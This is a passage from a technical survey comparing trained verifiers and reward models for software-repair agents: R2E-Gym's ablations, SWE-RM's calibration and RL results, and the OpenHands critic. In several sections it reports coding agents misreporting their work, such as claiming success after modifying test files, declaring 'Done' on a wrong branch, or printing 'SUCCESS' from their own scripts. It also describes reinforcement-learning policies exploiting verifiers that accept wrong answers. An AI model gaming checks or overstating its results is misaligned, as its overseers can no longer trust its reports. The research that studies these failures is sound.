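"Thoughts" are the text the agent writes around its actions. The middle row's published label, "Traj. - Thoughts", is ambiguous, but a draft heading left in the source of *R2E-Gym* reads "Final Patch + Traj. - Thoughts". The dash is a minus sign, so this verifier received everything except the thoughts.

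Removing the thoughts lowered Best@26 by 1.4 points (seven tasks), while removing the whole trajectory lowered it by 5.2 points (26 tasks). Without the thoughts, the commands, edits and tool outputs therefore still provide most of the trajectory's benefit to selection. Jain and colleagues conclude that verifiers rely heavily on trajectory features such as thoughts, but the selection results are stronger evidence of reliance on the trajectory as a whole than on the thoughts.

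The seven-task gap could also be luck. If the two verifiers' choices led to different outcomes on 50 tasks, chance alone would often produce a gap of about that size. The *R2E-Gym* draft also contains unpublished rows, which deserve little weight. One gives a Best@26 of 42.2% for what appears to be a verifier trained without any of the agent's messages, including its actions. If that figure is sound, differences of about a point mean little.

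The thoughts matter more for accuracy, where they account for 3.05 of the 3.81 points lost by removing the trajectory. This may be because a verifier can also raise its accuracy, like its pooled AUC, by recognizing hard tasks, and an agent's comments about its difficulties may show that a task is hard. Jain and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The ablation can't fully measure how much the original verifier relies on the thoughts, because each reduced verifier was a new model that could learn to use other evidence. For instance, if the agent writes that its script ran without errors, the tool output usually shows the same thing. The results are also net figures, so the table would look the same if the thoughts had led to a better choice on 30 tasks and a worse one on 23.

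### The failed sympy attempt

The main evidence that the agent's text can mislead the verifier is one attempt to fix a bug in sympy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. The bug was in a function that checks whether a mapping between two groups preserves their structure. The agent replaced a call to a method that permutations lack, and its script then ran without errors. The verifier output YES, although the patch was wrong.

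Jain and colleagues examined the verifier's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier part of the text affects the model's prediction of the next token. They slid a window along the trajectory and averaged the weights used in predicting YES. One of the two highest-scoring windows was the agent's closing checklist, where it listed reproducing the issue, implementing a fix and handling edge cases. The other was a message that began "Great! The fix works." The project page for *R2E-Gym* presents such confident language as a misleading cue.

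A longer list of windows in the paper's appendix includes output from the agent's own script, which printed "SUCCESS" for two example groups. This is real tool output, but the agent chose the examples and wrote the success message. *Coupling Planning with Episodic Memory in LLM Agents for Software Issue Resolution* (2026) found similar problems in an audit of nine trajectories that ended with the agent claiming to have verified its fix. Some scripts printed a success message without running a relevant test, and some tests checked only what the patched code already did. Output like this can mislead even a verifier that never reads the agent's thoughts.

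The attention weights don't show that the confident wording caused the high score. A closing summary condenses the whole attempt and comes just before the verifier's answer, so even a sound verifier might give it a lot of attention. Linking the pattern to mistakes would require at least the same measurements for correct attempts and for failures that the verifier rejected. A single example also can't show how often such mistakes happen.

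### When a claim of success is evidence

A claim of success helps a verifier only if it appears more often in successful attempts than in failed ones. In *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026), the coding agent Claude Code reported success on every challenge, including three where the patched program failed tests or the agent had modified test files. A verifier could not have used these reports to tell good patches from bad ones.

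Suppose instead that 80% of successes and 20% of failures end with a firm claim, and that the agent succeeds on 20% of its attempts. Out of 100 attempts, 16 successes and 16 failures then end with the claim. Choosing only among these raises the success rate from 20% to 50%, so the claim is useful evidence, but half of the chosen attempts are still failures. A verifier that relied on such a cue would therefore level off well below Pass@k, as R2E-Gym's did, although other weaknesses could produce the same curve.

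The cue can also stop being useful when the policy changes. If a new agent makes firm claims in nearly all of its failures, a verifier trained on more cautious agents will overrate those failures.

Many false reports are hard to catch because they are mostly true. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classed 69.3% of the unfaithful claims it studied as overstated success. One agent merged the requested changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done", but the pull request it was supposed to update tracked a different branch. To reject this attempt, a verifier has to compare the final claim with the request and with the branch the agent pushed.

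A language model that hasn't been trained as a verifier may reject almost nothing. In *SWE-Critix*, Hu and Chong (2026) asked such a model, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen, to judge 43,445 software trajectories. It recognized only 51 of the 14,704 failures. After training on test results, the same model recognized 64% of the failures but still accepted more than 5,000. Hu and Chong did not isolate the effect of the agents' claims, so some of these errors may have come from bugs that the model couldn't find.

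### An experiment that would isolate the wording

A direct test would keep the task, actions, tool outputs and patch fixed, change only the agent's text, and score every version with the same verifier, without retraining it. *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (2026) uses a similar design, changing only the verifier's view of a finished trajectory.

The rewrites should separate tone from content. One version would remove "Great!" and "successfully" but keep every factual claim, another would add doubts, and a third would add false claims, such as a test run that never took place. A plain paraphrase would serve as a control, because a verifier may react to any unfamiliar text and confident words don't always raise scores. *Style over Substance?* (2026) edited the wording of research papers and had three language models review them. Adding hedges to confident versions lowered the scores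 from all three, but so did adding emphatic words to cautious versions.

Confident wording might raise every candidate's score equally, so a change in scores doesn't by itself show that selection suffers. To test selection, one could rewrite all 26 accounts for each task in the same neutral tone and measure Best@26 again. If it rose, the original tone had hurt selection more than it helped. If it fell, the tone had carried useful information.

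*Gaming the Judge* (2026) later found that rewriting only a web agent's reasoning can make prompted judges accept many more failures, and that made-up progress misleads them more than changes in style do. Trained verifiers of software agents could be more or less susceptible than these judges, because their training includes failures in which the agent makes confident claims.

### Faults in generated tests

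Tests avoid the problem of persuasive text but have other faults. Jain and colleagues count a generated test as distinguishing if the best wrong patch and the best right patch get different results on it. On most tasks, fewer than 20% of the tests did this, which means at most one test in a script of ten. The standard is strict, because a test that rejects 20 wrong patches doesn't count if a twenty-first passes along with a correct one. It is still relevant to ranking, because that remaining wrong patch can tie with the correct one for first place.

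Many tests passed on the original buggy code, so they did not reproduce the bug. Others failed even on the correct patch, mainly because of errors in the tests. In one script for Django, most of the tests crashed on exceptions that the script didn't handle, so they could not distinguish between patches.

Jain and colleagues call a test toxic if a wrong patch passes it and every correct patch fails it. Toxic tests were rare overall, but on a small share of tasks they made up as much as 10% of the tests. When few other tests distinguish between patches, one toxic test can cause a wrong patch to be chosen.

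Newer models write better tests, but they are still unreliable. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran generated test suites on 82,579 patches for 619 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's suites rejected 88.57% of the wrong patches but accepted only 50.20% of the correct ones. The suites reproduced the bug and judged every patch correctly on 9.21% of tasks. That standard is hard to meet with an average of 133 patches per task, and the team had removed tasks whose bugs were easy to reproduce.

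One of these suites, for the web server Caddy, did not check the order of network addresses, which the official tests do. It also required an error message for an empty setting, which the official tests don't. The bug report specified neither behaviour. Failing a correct patch on a test does less harm in ranking than in a pass-or-fail check, because the patch can still rank first if it passes more tests than the other candidates.

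Passing every generated test doesn't guarantee that a patch is correct either. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) cites two sets of patches that had passed generated tests. In the first set, 50 of 229 patches failed the hidden evaluation, and in the second, 58 of 176 failed.

### Adding test results to the verifier's score

Jain and colleagues' hybrid method first keeps the $n$ candidates with the highest scores from the trained verifier. It then adds each candidate's verifier score $v$ to its test score $t$:

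$$h = \begin{cases} v + t & \text{if } v \text{ is among the top } n,\\ -\infty & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The test score is a whole number, while $v$ lies between 0 and 1. Once a candidate is on the shortlist, passing one more test therefore outweighs practically any difference in verifier scores. The trained verifier draws up the shortlist and breaks ties. An invented example with $n = 3$ shows both effects:

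| Candidate | Verifier score | Tests passed | Hybrid score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patch with a confident summary | 0.95 | 4 | 4.95 |
| Correct patch | 0.80 | 7 | 7.80 |
| Patch that misses an edge case | 0.60 | 7 | 7.60 |
| Wrong patch favoured by a toxic test | 0.10 | 8 | excluded |

The trained verifier alone would select the first patch, and the tests alone would select the last. The hybrid excludes the last patch and ranks the first below the other two because of its test results. It then uses the verifier score to select the correct patch over the one that misses an edge case.

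On SWE-bench Verified, the hybrid reached 51.0% with 26 attempts, the best result for an open-weight system in spring 2025. That is 41 more tasks than the trained verifier solved alone. The team also measured versions with parts removed or replaced:

| Method | Best@26 |
|---|---|
| Trained verifier alone | 42.8% |
| Trained verifier with regression tests only | 47.4% |
| Hybrid with tests from Agentless, an earlier system | 48.8% |
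| Hybrid without the shortlist | 49.8% |
| Full hybrid | 51.0% |

More than half of the improvement came from the projects' existing tests, which need no testing agent. The shortlist added only six tasks, so its benefit is uncertain. In a separate comparison, increasing the attempts per task from 16 to 21 raised the hybrid's result from 47.6% to 48.4%, while adding five runs of the testing agent instead raised it to 49.3%. Distinguishing better between existing patches therefore helped more here than generating more of them, and test runs usually cost less too.

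The combination helps because a wrong patch has to do well on two different checks. Suppose each check alone overrates 10% of wrong patches. With 20 wrong patches in a pool, the chance that at least one gets past a single check is 88%. If the checks' errors are independent, only 1% of wrong patches get past both, and the chance that at least one in the pool does so falls to 18%. If half of the patches that get past one check also get past the other, that chance is 64%.

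R2E-Gym scored more than seven points higher with both verifiers than with either alone, which suggests that their errors overlapped only in part. Shum and colleagues cite DeepSWE, another software agent, as also gaining from combining the two kinds of verifier. Some overlap is still likely, because Jain and colleagues built both verifiers from Qwen models and trained both partly on Claude's output. A vague bug report can also lead the agent and the testing agent to the same misreading. The wrong patch then passes the generated tests, and the agent's summary confidently describes a fix for the same wrong problem.

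## SWE-RM: equal ranking, unequal calibration

SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym judged their verifiers mainly by how many tasks selection solved. A verifier can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning (RL). The agent attempts training tasks, the verifier scores each attempt, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In December 2025, Shum and colleagues reported that two verifiers gave almost the same benefit for selection, but RL training improved the agent steadily with one and collapsed with the other. They concluded that Best@k alone is not enough to judge a verifier, and built SWE-RM to do well on AUC and calibration too.

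### Verifiers A and B

SWE-RM reports AUC and ten-bin ECE over 32 attempts at each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The calibration figures for verifiers A and B come from attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max, which solves 67.0% of the tasks with one attempt.

| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from selection | +4.7 points | +4.5 points |
| AUC | 0.764 | 0.669 |
| ECE | 0.077 | 0.210 |
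| RL with this verifier as reward | steady improvement | instability, then collapse |
| Training trajectories | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Successes to failures in training | 2:1 | 1:4 |
| Agents that produced the training data | on-policy and off-policy | off-policy only |
| Source of training tasks | several collections | SWE-rebench only |

The gains from selection with A and B differ by one task out of 500, but their AUCs differ by 0.095 and B's ECE is nearly three times A's. On eight randomly chosen tasks, A mostly gave high scores to successes and low scores to failures, while B gave some successes very low scores and some failures high ones.

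Selection can hide this overlap, because a right top choice is enough even if B scores several other successes below the failures.

### How RL uses the scores

In Shum and colleagues' RL set-up, the policy makes 16 attempts at each training problem. Each attempt $i$ gets a reward $r_i$, which the algorithm converts to an advantage by comparing it with the other rewards for the same problem:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_{16})}.$$

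Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if the advantage is negative, so all 16 scores affect the policy. A verifier that ranks a good attempt first but orders the other 15 badly can still cause training to make worse actions more likely.

The formula also cancels some kinds of miscalibration. If a verifier overrates every attempt by 0.2, the mean also rises by 0.2 and the advantages stay the same. If it gives every attempt half its true probability of success, the differences from the mean and the standard deviation both halve, so the advantages are again unchanged. Either verifier could have a high ECE and still train the policy exactly as a calibrated one would.

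A wrong base rate has some effect, because correcting it multiplies the odds and so changes the spacing between scores. Suppose that a fifth of a verifier's training examples were successes, while the policy succeeds on 67% of its attempts. Here are four attempts at one problem, before and after the base-rate correction:

| Verifier's score | Advantage | Corrected score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
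| 0.80 | 1.45 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| 0.30 | −0.48 | 0.78 | −0.01 |
| 0.10 | −1.26 | 0.47 | −1.61 |

Compared with the corrected scores, the uncorrected scores put more weight on encouraging the best attempt and less on discouraging the worst. This may well affect how fast the policy learns. But the attempts stay in the same order, so this error alone seems unlikely to make training collapse.

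Dividing by the standard deviation also risks amplifying meaningless differences between scores. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail and the reward comes from tests, every reward is the same and the policy learns nothing from that problem. A verifier might instead score those failures between 0.02 and 0.05. The division gives these small differences the same spread as large ones, so a verifier that separates attempts poorly within a task can train the policy on noise or on the verifier's own biases.

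### More data, better probabilities

SWE-RM follows SWE-Gym's YES/NO recipe, with the patch added after the trajectory. Its base model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token. The team collected more than 400,000 trajectories from Qwen3-Coder-Max, the smaller Qwen3-Coder-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. They trained the final verifier for a single pass on the usable trajectories, about 100,000 from roughly 170 projects. SWE-Gym's verifier used 2,636 trajectories from 11 projects.

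To measure the effect of data size, Shum and colleagues trained five verifiers on samples of this data:

| Training trajectories | ECE |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.481 |
| 2,000 | 0.158 |
| 5,000 | 0.232 |
| 25,000 | 0.137 |
| 100,000 | 0.067 |

The ECE with 500 examples is about seven times the ECE with 100,000, and about as bad as that of a verifier with no skill. If the policy was Qwen3-Coder-Flash, as the success rates in this experiment suggest, a verifier that scored every attempt at 1 would have an ECE of 0.484. More examples didn't always help, since the ECE was higher with 5,000 than with 2,000. That reversal may be chance, because only one verifier was trained on each number of examples.

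The amount of training data also changed the effect of adding candidates. Best@k generally rose with k when there were more than about 20,000 training examples, but could fall when there were fewer than about 5,000. The team attributes the decline to attempts unlike anything in the training data, which a larger pool is more likely to contain. This fits the earlier argument about unfamiliar attempts, but the team did not report whether the failed attempts that scored highest were the unfamiliar ones.

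Selection improved up to 25,000 examples but improved little over the next 75,000, while ECE fell by half over the same range. A developer who tracked only Best@k might have stopped collecting data at 25,000 and ended up with much less accurate probabilities.

### Successes and failures in the training mix

The team next kept the amount of training data fixed and varied the ratio of successes to failures. The table below shows the results for Qwen3-Coder-Max. The second and third columns, added here and calculated from Shum and colleagues' table, give the share of successes in training and how far that share is from the agent's 67.0% success rate.

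| Successes to failures | Share of successes | Distance from 67.0% | ECE | AUC | Best@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 67% | 0.00 | 0.121 | 0.755 | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 50% | 0.17 | 0.157 | 0.734 | 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 33% | 0.34 | 0.371 | 0.736 | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 20% | 0.47 | 0.299 | 0.742 | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 11% | 0.56 | 0.541 | 0.738 | 70.6% |

ECE ranges from 0.121 to 0.541 across the verifiers, while Best@32 varies by only 2.4 points, or 12 tasks. A lower ECE does not consistently come with a higher Best@32. The verifier with the worst ECE scored slightly higher on Best@32 than the 1:1 verifier, and the 1:4 verifier scored highest despite an ECE of 0.299.

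Most of the pattern in ECE follows from the mismatch between the training mix and the agent's success rate. Suppose that a verifier is calibrated on a training mix with a share $s$ of successes, and that the agent succeeds at a rate $p$. Let $D$ be the difference between the average score of successes and the average score of failures. On the training mix, the average score is $s$. If successes and failures look the same as before and only their proportions change, the new average score is $s + (p-s)D$. The scores are all off in the same direction, so ECE is the size of the gap between the success rate and the average score:

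$$\text{ECE} = |p-s|\,(1-D).$$

For a verifier with an AUC near 0.74, $D$ would typically be below 0.2, so the predicted ECE is somewhat smaller than the distance in the third column. The 1:1 and 1:8 rows fit this well. The ECE in the 1:2 row is a little too high, and the 2:1 row has an ECE of 0.121 where the mismatch would produce almost none, so the verifiers have other errors too. The 1:4 row doesn't fit, since its ECE should be about 0.4, and the paper doesn't explain why it is lower than in the 1:2 row.

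The results for Qwen3-Coder-Flash provide a second check because its success rate is 51.6%. If the same five verifiers scored both agents, as the table seems to show, the last three should underestimate both, and should be further off for Max by up to 0.154, the difference in success rates. Their ECE is indeed higher for Max, by 0.136, 0.114 and 0.192. The difference for the 1:4 verifier is also roughly as expected, so whatever made its scores unusually high seems to have affected both agents alike. But the mismatch should also make 1:1 the best-calibrated ratio for Flash, and its ECE was 0.132, compared with 0.080 for 2:1.

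Shum and colleagues chose 2:1 as their standard ratio because it generally gave the best overall results. The evidence that it is better for selection is thin, since selecting with the verifier trained at 1:4 solved four more tasks with Max and only two fewer with Flash. Its advantage in calibration partly reflects the tested agents' success rates. A verifier trained at 2:1 would probably be badly overconfident on a benchmark where the agent succeeds 20% of the time.

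SWE-RM does not include the simple base-rate correction as a baseline. For the 1:8 verifier and Qwen3-Coder-Max, the correction multiplies the odds by about 16, turning a score of 0.11 into 0.67 and 0.30 into 0.87. Without that baseline, the table can't show how much choosing a better ratio improves calibration compared with correcting the scores afterwards.

### Which agents and which tasks

SWE-RM trained its on-policy verifiers on attempts by the same agent they would judge, and its off-policy verifiers on attempts by Claude Sonnet 4. The off-policy data worked almost as well as the on-policy data, whereas in SWE-Gym's experiments off-policy data had been nearly useless on its own.

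| Agent and measure | On-policy data | Off-policy data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash, AUC | 0.785 | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Flash, ECE | 0.148 | 0.113 | 0.033 |
| Flash, Best@32 | 58.6% | 58.2% | 59.6% |
| Max, AUC | 0.727 | 0.728 | 0.751 |
| Max, ECE | 0.067 | 0.145 | 0.082 |
| Max, Best@32 | 71.0% | 70.6% | 70.2% |

The mixture had the best AUC for both agents. It also gave the best selection results for Flash but the worst for Max, where the three results are within four tasks of each other. Off-policy data may do less harm here than in SWE-Gym because the verifiers had more training data, or because the agents resemble each other more. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

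The team also compared three collections of training tasks: SWE-rebench, SWE-smith and SWE-Gym. Training on SWE-rebench alone gave the highest AUC for both agents, 0.814 and 0.774. Training on SWE-smith alone gave the worst selection but a low ECE, 0.033 and 0.039. Shum and colleagues conclude that adding SWE-smith and SWE-Gym to SWE-rebench improves calibration. ECE did fall slightly with all three, to 0.067 and 0.033, but adding only SWE-smith raised it to 0.138 and 0.107, worse than with either collection alone. How a collection affects calibration seems hard to predict, and some of these differences could be due to chance.

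### Attempts too long to score

A verifier can score a trajectory only if all of it fits in the verifier's context window, the amount of text it can read at once. The verifiers in SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym read up to 32,000 tokens, but modern agents often produce much longer trajectories.

| Context window (tokens) | Trajectories that fit | Best@32 |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.5% | 66.8% |
| 32,000 | 12.5% | 67.4% |
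| 64,000 | 88.3% | 70.6% |
| 128,000 | 99.5% | 73.0% |
| 256,000 | 100% | 74.4% |

The selection figures match those for Qwen3-Coder-Max elsewhere in the paper. With a 16,000-token context window, the verifier can score almost no attempts, and the success rate is about the same as with a single attempt. At 32,000 tokens, only four of the 32 attempts per task fit on average. A correct attempt that is too long to fit cannot be selected, however accurately the verifier scores the ones that fit.

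The last step, from a window of 128,000 tokens to one of 256,000, adds only 0.5% of the trajectories, about 80 out of 16,000, yet Best@32 rises by a surprising 1.4 points, or seven tasks. This could happen if the longest attempts are the only successes on several hard tasks, but chance may account for much of the gain. A verifier with a 256,000-token window also needs about twice the graphics memory of one with a 32,000-token window.

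### SWE-RM against earlier verifiers

The final verifier raised Qwen3-Coder-Max from 67.0% to 74.6%, the best result for an open model at the time. It raised Qwen3-Coder-Flash by 10.4 points and OpenHands-LM-32B, an older and weaker agent model, by 11.6 points. The table compares the final verifier with SWE-Gym's verifier and DeepSWE's two verifiers, which improved on R2E-Gym's trained verifier and generated tests. Agentless also ranks patches by generated tests.

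| Method | OpenHands-LM: Best@32 | Flash: Best@32 | Max: Best@32 | Max: AUC | Max: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 37.2% | 51.6% | 67.0% | – | – |
| Agentless tests | 42.4% | 52.6% | 65.0% | – | – |
| DeepSWE tests | 44.2% | 54.6% | 67.6% | – | – |
| SWE-Gym verifier | 41.6% | 51.2% | 65.4% | 0.752 | 0.283 |
| DeepSWE trained verifier | 44.6% | 53.2% | 66.2% | 0.740 | 0.139 |
| SWE-RM | 48.8% | 62.0% | 74.6% | 0.768 | 0.047 |

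The older trained verifiers still help the weak agent. With the strongest agent, both do slightly worse than taking a single attempt.

AUC doesn't explain the size of SWE-RM's lead. On Flash's attempts, SWE-RM has an AUC of 0.783 and SWE-Gym's verifier has 0.776, yet SWE-RM's selections solve 54 more tasks. The context window could explain much of this lead. When SWE-RM is limited to 32,000 tokens, the same window as SWE-Gym's verifier, it reaches 67.4% on Max's attempts and its lead falls from 9.2 points to 2.0. Its lead over DeepSWE's trained verifier, which reads 76,000 tokens, falls from 8.4 points to 4.4 when SWE-RM is limited to 64,000. Shum and colleagues don't explain how they treated attempts that were too long for the older verifiers, or whether those attempts count in the AUC. Being able to read the whole attempt is useful in practice, but a lead that comes from it doesn't show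 that SWE-RM judges the same text better.

The comparison also includes the calibration error of SWE-Gym's verifier, which Pan and colleagues had not measured. Its ECE on Flash's attempts was 0.223. A mismatch in base rates should explain almost none of this error, because Pan's team trained the verifier on equal numbers of successes and failures, and Flash succeeds on about half of its attempts. Possible causes include over-training on a small dataset and the large differences between Flash's attempts and the 2024 trajectories used for training.

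SWE-RM was better calibrated than its training mix would suggest. OpenHands-LM-32B succeeds on about 37% of its attempts, so a verifier trained at 2:1 could have an ECE of nearly 0.3 from the mismatch alone. SWE-RM's was 0.080. Since ECE can't be smaller than the gap between the average score and the success rate, SWE-RM's average score for this agent was at most about 0.45, while for Max it was at least 0.62. Its scores evidently reflect signs in the trajectory that an agent is weaker or is struggling with a task. The base-rate correction can't account for these signs because it assumes that successes and failures look the same for every agent.

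None of these ECE figures measures calibration after selection. If the 500 patches SWE-RM selected for Max had an average score of 0.95 and succeeded 74.6% of the time, their average score would exceed their success rate by 0.20, but they could account for only about 0.006 of the overall ECE. Shum and colleagues don't report the selected patches' scores, so even with an ECE of 0.047, a user can't tell how far to trust those scores.

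### SWE-RM as a reward

For RL, the team combined SWE-RM's score $v$, which lies between 0 and 1, with the result of the tests:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + v & \text{if the attempt passes the tests,}\\ -0.5 + v & \text{if it is unfinished,}\\ v & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A passing attempt scores at least 1 and a failing one at most 1, so the verifier can't rank a failure above a success. It ranks attempts with the same test result, which the tests alone can't distinguish. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* later applied the same principle without a separate verifier, using a bounded bonus based on the policy's comparisons of its own attempts. This also improved results on SWE-bench Verified.

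The team trained a 30-billion-parameter policy with four different rewards and then measured it with one attempt per task. With the combined reward, it solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% with tests alone. SWE-RM's score alone gave faster progress at first but weaker results later in training. The policies were also tested on other benchmarks:

| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
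|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| "Poorly calibrated" verifier only | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The three-point gain on SWE-bench Verified amounts to 15 of its 500 tasks. The combined reward also leads by 1.5 to 2.5 points on each of the other benchmarks, so the gain is probably not due to chance in the choice of tasks. It could still come from random variation in training, because every benchmark tests the same four policies and the paper shows one training run for each reward.

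The last row doesn't isolate the effect of calibration, because that verifier also had less training data and a lower AUC than SWE-RM. It was trained on 5,000 examples, all off-policy and from SWE-rebench, compared with about 100,000 for SWE-RM. A verifier trained on so little data may be worse at telling good attempts from bad ones.

### Why did training with B collapse?

Verifiers A and B are better matched in data size, but they differ in the ratio of successes to failures, the agents that produced the data, and the source of the tasks. B is also much worse at separating successes from failures. Any of these differences could have caused the collapse, directly or by affecting the others.

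The ablations don't explain B's low AUC. For Max, using a 1:4 ratio instead of 2:1 lowered AUC by 0.013, and using only off-policy data instead of the mixture lowered it by 0.023. Using SWE-rebench alone raised it slightly. Together these changes would lower AUC by about 0.03, much less than the 0.095 gap between A and B, and every verifier in the ablations had an AUC of at least 0.727. Shum and colleagues describe A and B as early, small-scale versions, so B may have had another fault.

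Theory gives discrimination the larger role. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed RL with a verifier that only accepts or rejects, and with the same kind of advantage formula. Let $J$ be the share of correct attempts that the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong attempts that it accepts. The difference between the average advantages of correct and wrong attempts is then

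$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{A}\mid\text{correct}] - \mathbb{E}[\hat{A}\mid\text{wrong}] = \frac{J}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If $J$ is positive, correct behaviour becomes more common, and noise only slows the process. If $J$ is negative, wrong behaviour takes over. Experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems showed the predicted switch at zero. For a verifier with continuous scores, the same algebra puts the difference between the average scores of correct and wrong attempts in place of $J$. Calibration doesn't appear in the formula.

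Under this theory, B should have worked, but more slowly than A. $J$ is the height of the ROC curve above the diagonal at a single cut-off. The average height is AUC minus 0.5, which is 0.17 for B and 0.26 for A. But these figures pool all tasks, while RL compares attempts at the same problem. Within many individual tasks, B's value could be close to zero, although its gain from selection shows that it could rank attempts to some extent at the start.

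The theory assumes that errors are random once we know whether an attempt is correct. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and found that random errors mostly slow learning, but that training can stall or collapse when the policy can learn to produce wrong attempts that the verifier accepts. In one controlled experiment they cite, a checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the policy's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. Weak rewards do less harm when the policy doesn't exploit them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested software test suites that accepted too many wrong programs but were right more often than not, and found that training did not amplify the wrong behaviour.

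B may have made errors that the policy could exploit. Its training data came only from other agents, so it included none of the policy's own failures. As RL changed the policy, its attempts could also have become less like B's training data. Gupta and Joshi cite one verifier whose rate of rejecting wrong answers fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them got stronger. The Qwen Team (2026) later concluded in *The Verification Horizon* that no fixed reward function remains effective as the policy keeps improving.

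This remains a guess about B, because the SWE-RM paper doesn't describe what the policy was doing when training collapsed. Random noise could also have caused the collapse. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which an 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, although $J$ was 0.4 and the theory predicted only slower learning.

SWE-RM argues mathematically in its appendix that calibration matters, but two steps of the argument don't hold. The first is the claim that a calibrated verifier gives the same average RL update as using true outcomes as the reward. The task-only verifier from the earlier example is calibrated, but it gives every attempt at a task the same score, so the policy learns nothing from it.

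The second faulty step concerns the variance of the updates. Let $g^\star$ be the update with calibrated scores and $\delta$ the change that miscalibration makes to it. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(g^\star+\delta) = \operatorname{Var}(g^\star) + \operatorname{Var}(\delta) + 2\operatorname{Cov}(g^\star,\delta).$$

Shum and colleagues conclude that miscalibration always increases the variance. This doesn't follow, because the covariance can be negative. For example, a verifier that gives every attempt half its true probability of success halves each update in their analysis, which cuts the variance to a quarter. Miscalibration can still distort training when it varies from one attempt to another, but a high ECE doesn't show whether it varies.

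Two verifiers from the ratio experiment could help answer the question. With Qwen3-Coder-Max, the 1:1 and 1:8 verifiers have almost the same AUC (0.734 and 0.738) and Best@32 (70.2% and 70.6%), but their ECE is 0.157 and 0.541. Nobody has reported RL runs with these two as the reward. A stricter test would be to apply a strictly increasing function to verifier A's scores, which preserves their ranking, so that its ECE matches B's 0.210. If a policy trained on the rescaled scores still improved steadily, that form of poor calibration would be an unlikely cause of B's collapse.

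## The OpenHands critic: new users, new agent models

Outside benchmarks, people rarely have hidden tests that show whether an agent succeeded. OpenHands, which develops an open-source software agent of the same name, therefore trained a verifier on records of people using its agent. It presented the verifier in *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (March 2026), and also measured distribution shift from benchmarks to real work and from one agent model to another.

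### Labels from merged code

Because a conversation with an agent can contain several requests, the team cut its conversations into about 152,000 segments, each running from a user's request to the end of the agent's work on it. Some segments have labels based on what later happened to the code. Developers usually propose a change as a pull request, which reviewers can revise, reject or merge into the project. The merge label records whether they merged it. The code-survival label is the share of the agent's lines that remain in the merged change, so if the agent wrote 100 lines and 80 remain, survival is 0.8.

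To compute survival, the team traced lines back to the segment that produced them and left a segment unlabelled if the evidence was ambiguous. Only 4% of segments have a survival label, and 6% have a merge label.

Both labels are noisy. A good patch may stay unmerged because the reviewer is busy, and faulty code may survive because nobody notices it. Every segment behind a pull request also gets the same merge label, even if the agent broke something in one segment and repaired it in the next. The labelled segments are probably not a fair sample either. If a user gives up before the agent commits any code, there are no lines to trace, so some of the clearest failures have no survival label. *The Verification Horizon* still calls users the most faithful verifiers, because they know what they wanted. It reports that using their feedback to improve a coding agent raised its score on a private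 benchmark by 13.3 points.

The rest of the training signal comes from 24 features that a language model annotates in the segments. Thirteen describe faults in the agent's behaviour, such as misunderstanding the request, skipping tests or repeating a failed action three or more times. Nine describe the user's reaction, such as a complaint or a request to undo the work, and two describe infrastructure problems. The verifier learns to predict the features and the outcome together, so it can also learn from segments with no outcome label.

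The critic is a small model with 4 billion parameters. It scores a segment in about a second, while OpenAI's o3 took 17 seconds to annotate one. On new segments, the critic predicts the annotated faults with an average AUC of 0.78. This measures agreement with o3's annotations, which may be wrong.

### Training objectives

The team compared verifiers trained on the outcome alone with verifiers trained on the outcome and the features. It also tried three ways to turn survival into a training target. For the segment with a survival of 0.8, they work as follows:

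- The strict label counts a segment as a success only if every line survives, so the target is 0.
- The lenient label requires at least half of the lines to survive, so the target is 1.
- Regression uses the share itself, 0.8, with squared error as the loss.

A score of 0.7 from a calibrated verifier would therefore mean a 70% chance that every line survives, a 70% chance that at least half do, or an expected survival of 70%, depending on the case. All of these verifiers also trained on 4,238 SWE-Gym trajectories, where success means passing the tests, so each verifier's score has to cover both code survival and passing tests.

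The selection test uses eight attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task, four by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four by Claude Opus 4.5. Best@k covers only the 148 tasks where at least one attempt succeeded and at least one failed.

| Training signal | AUC, real outcomes | AUC, SWE-bench | Best@2 | Best@4 | Best@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark data only | 0.48 (merge), 0.45 (survival) | 0.59 | 49.2% | 44.2% | 45.6% |
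| Merge | 0.64 | 0.64 | 58.5% | 57.1% | 57.1% |
| Merge and features | 0.58 | 0.64 | 66.8% | 72.4% | 72.1% |
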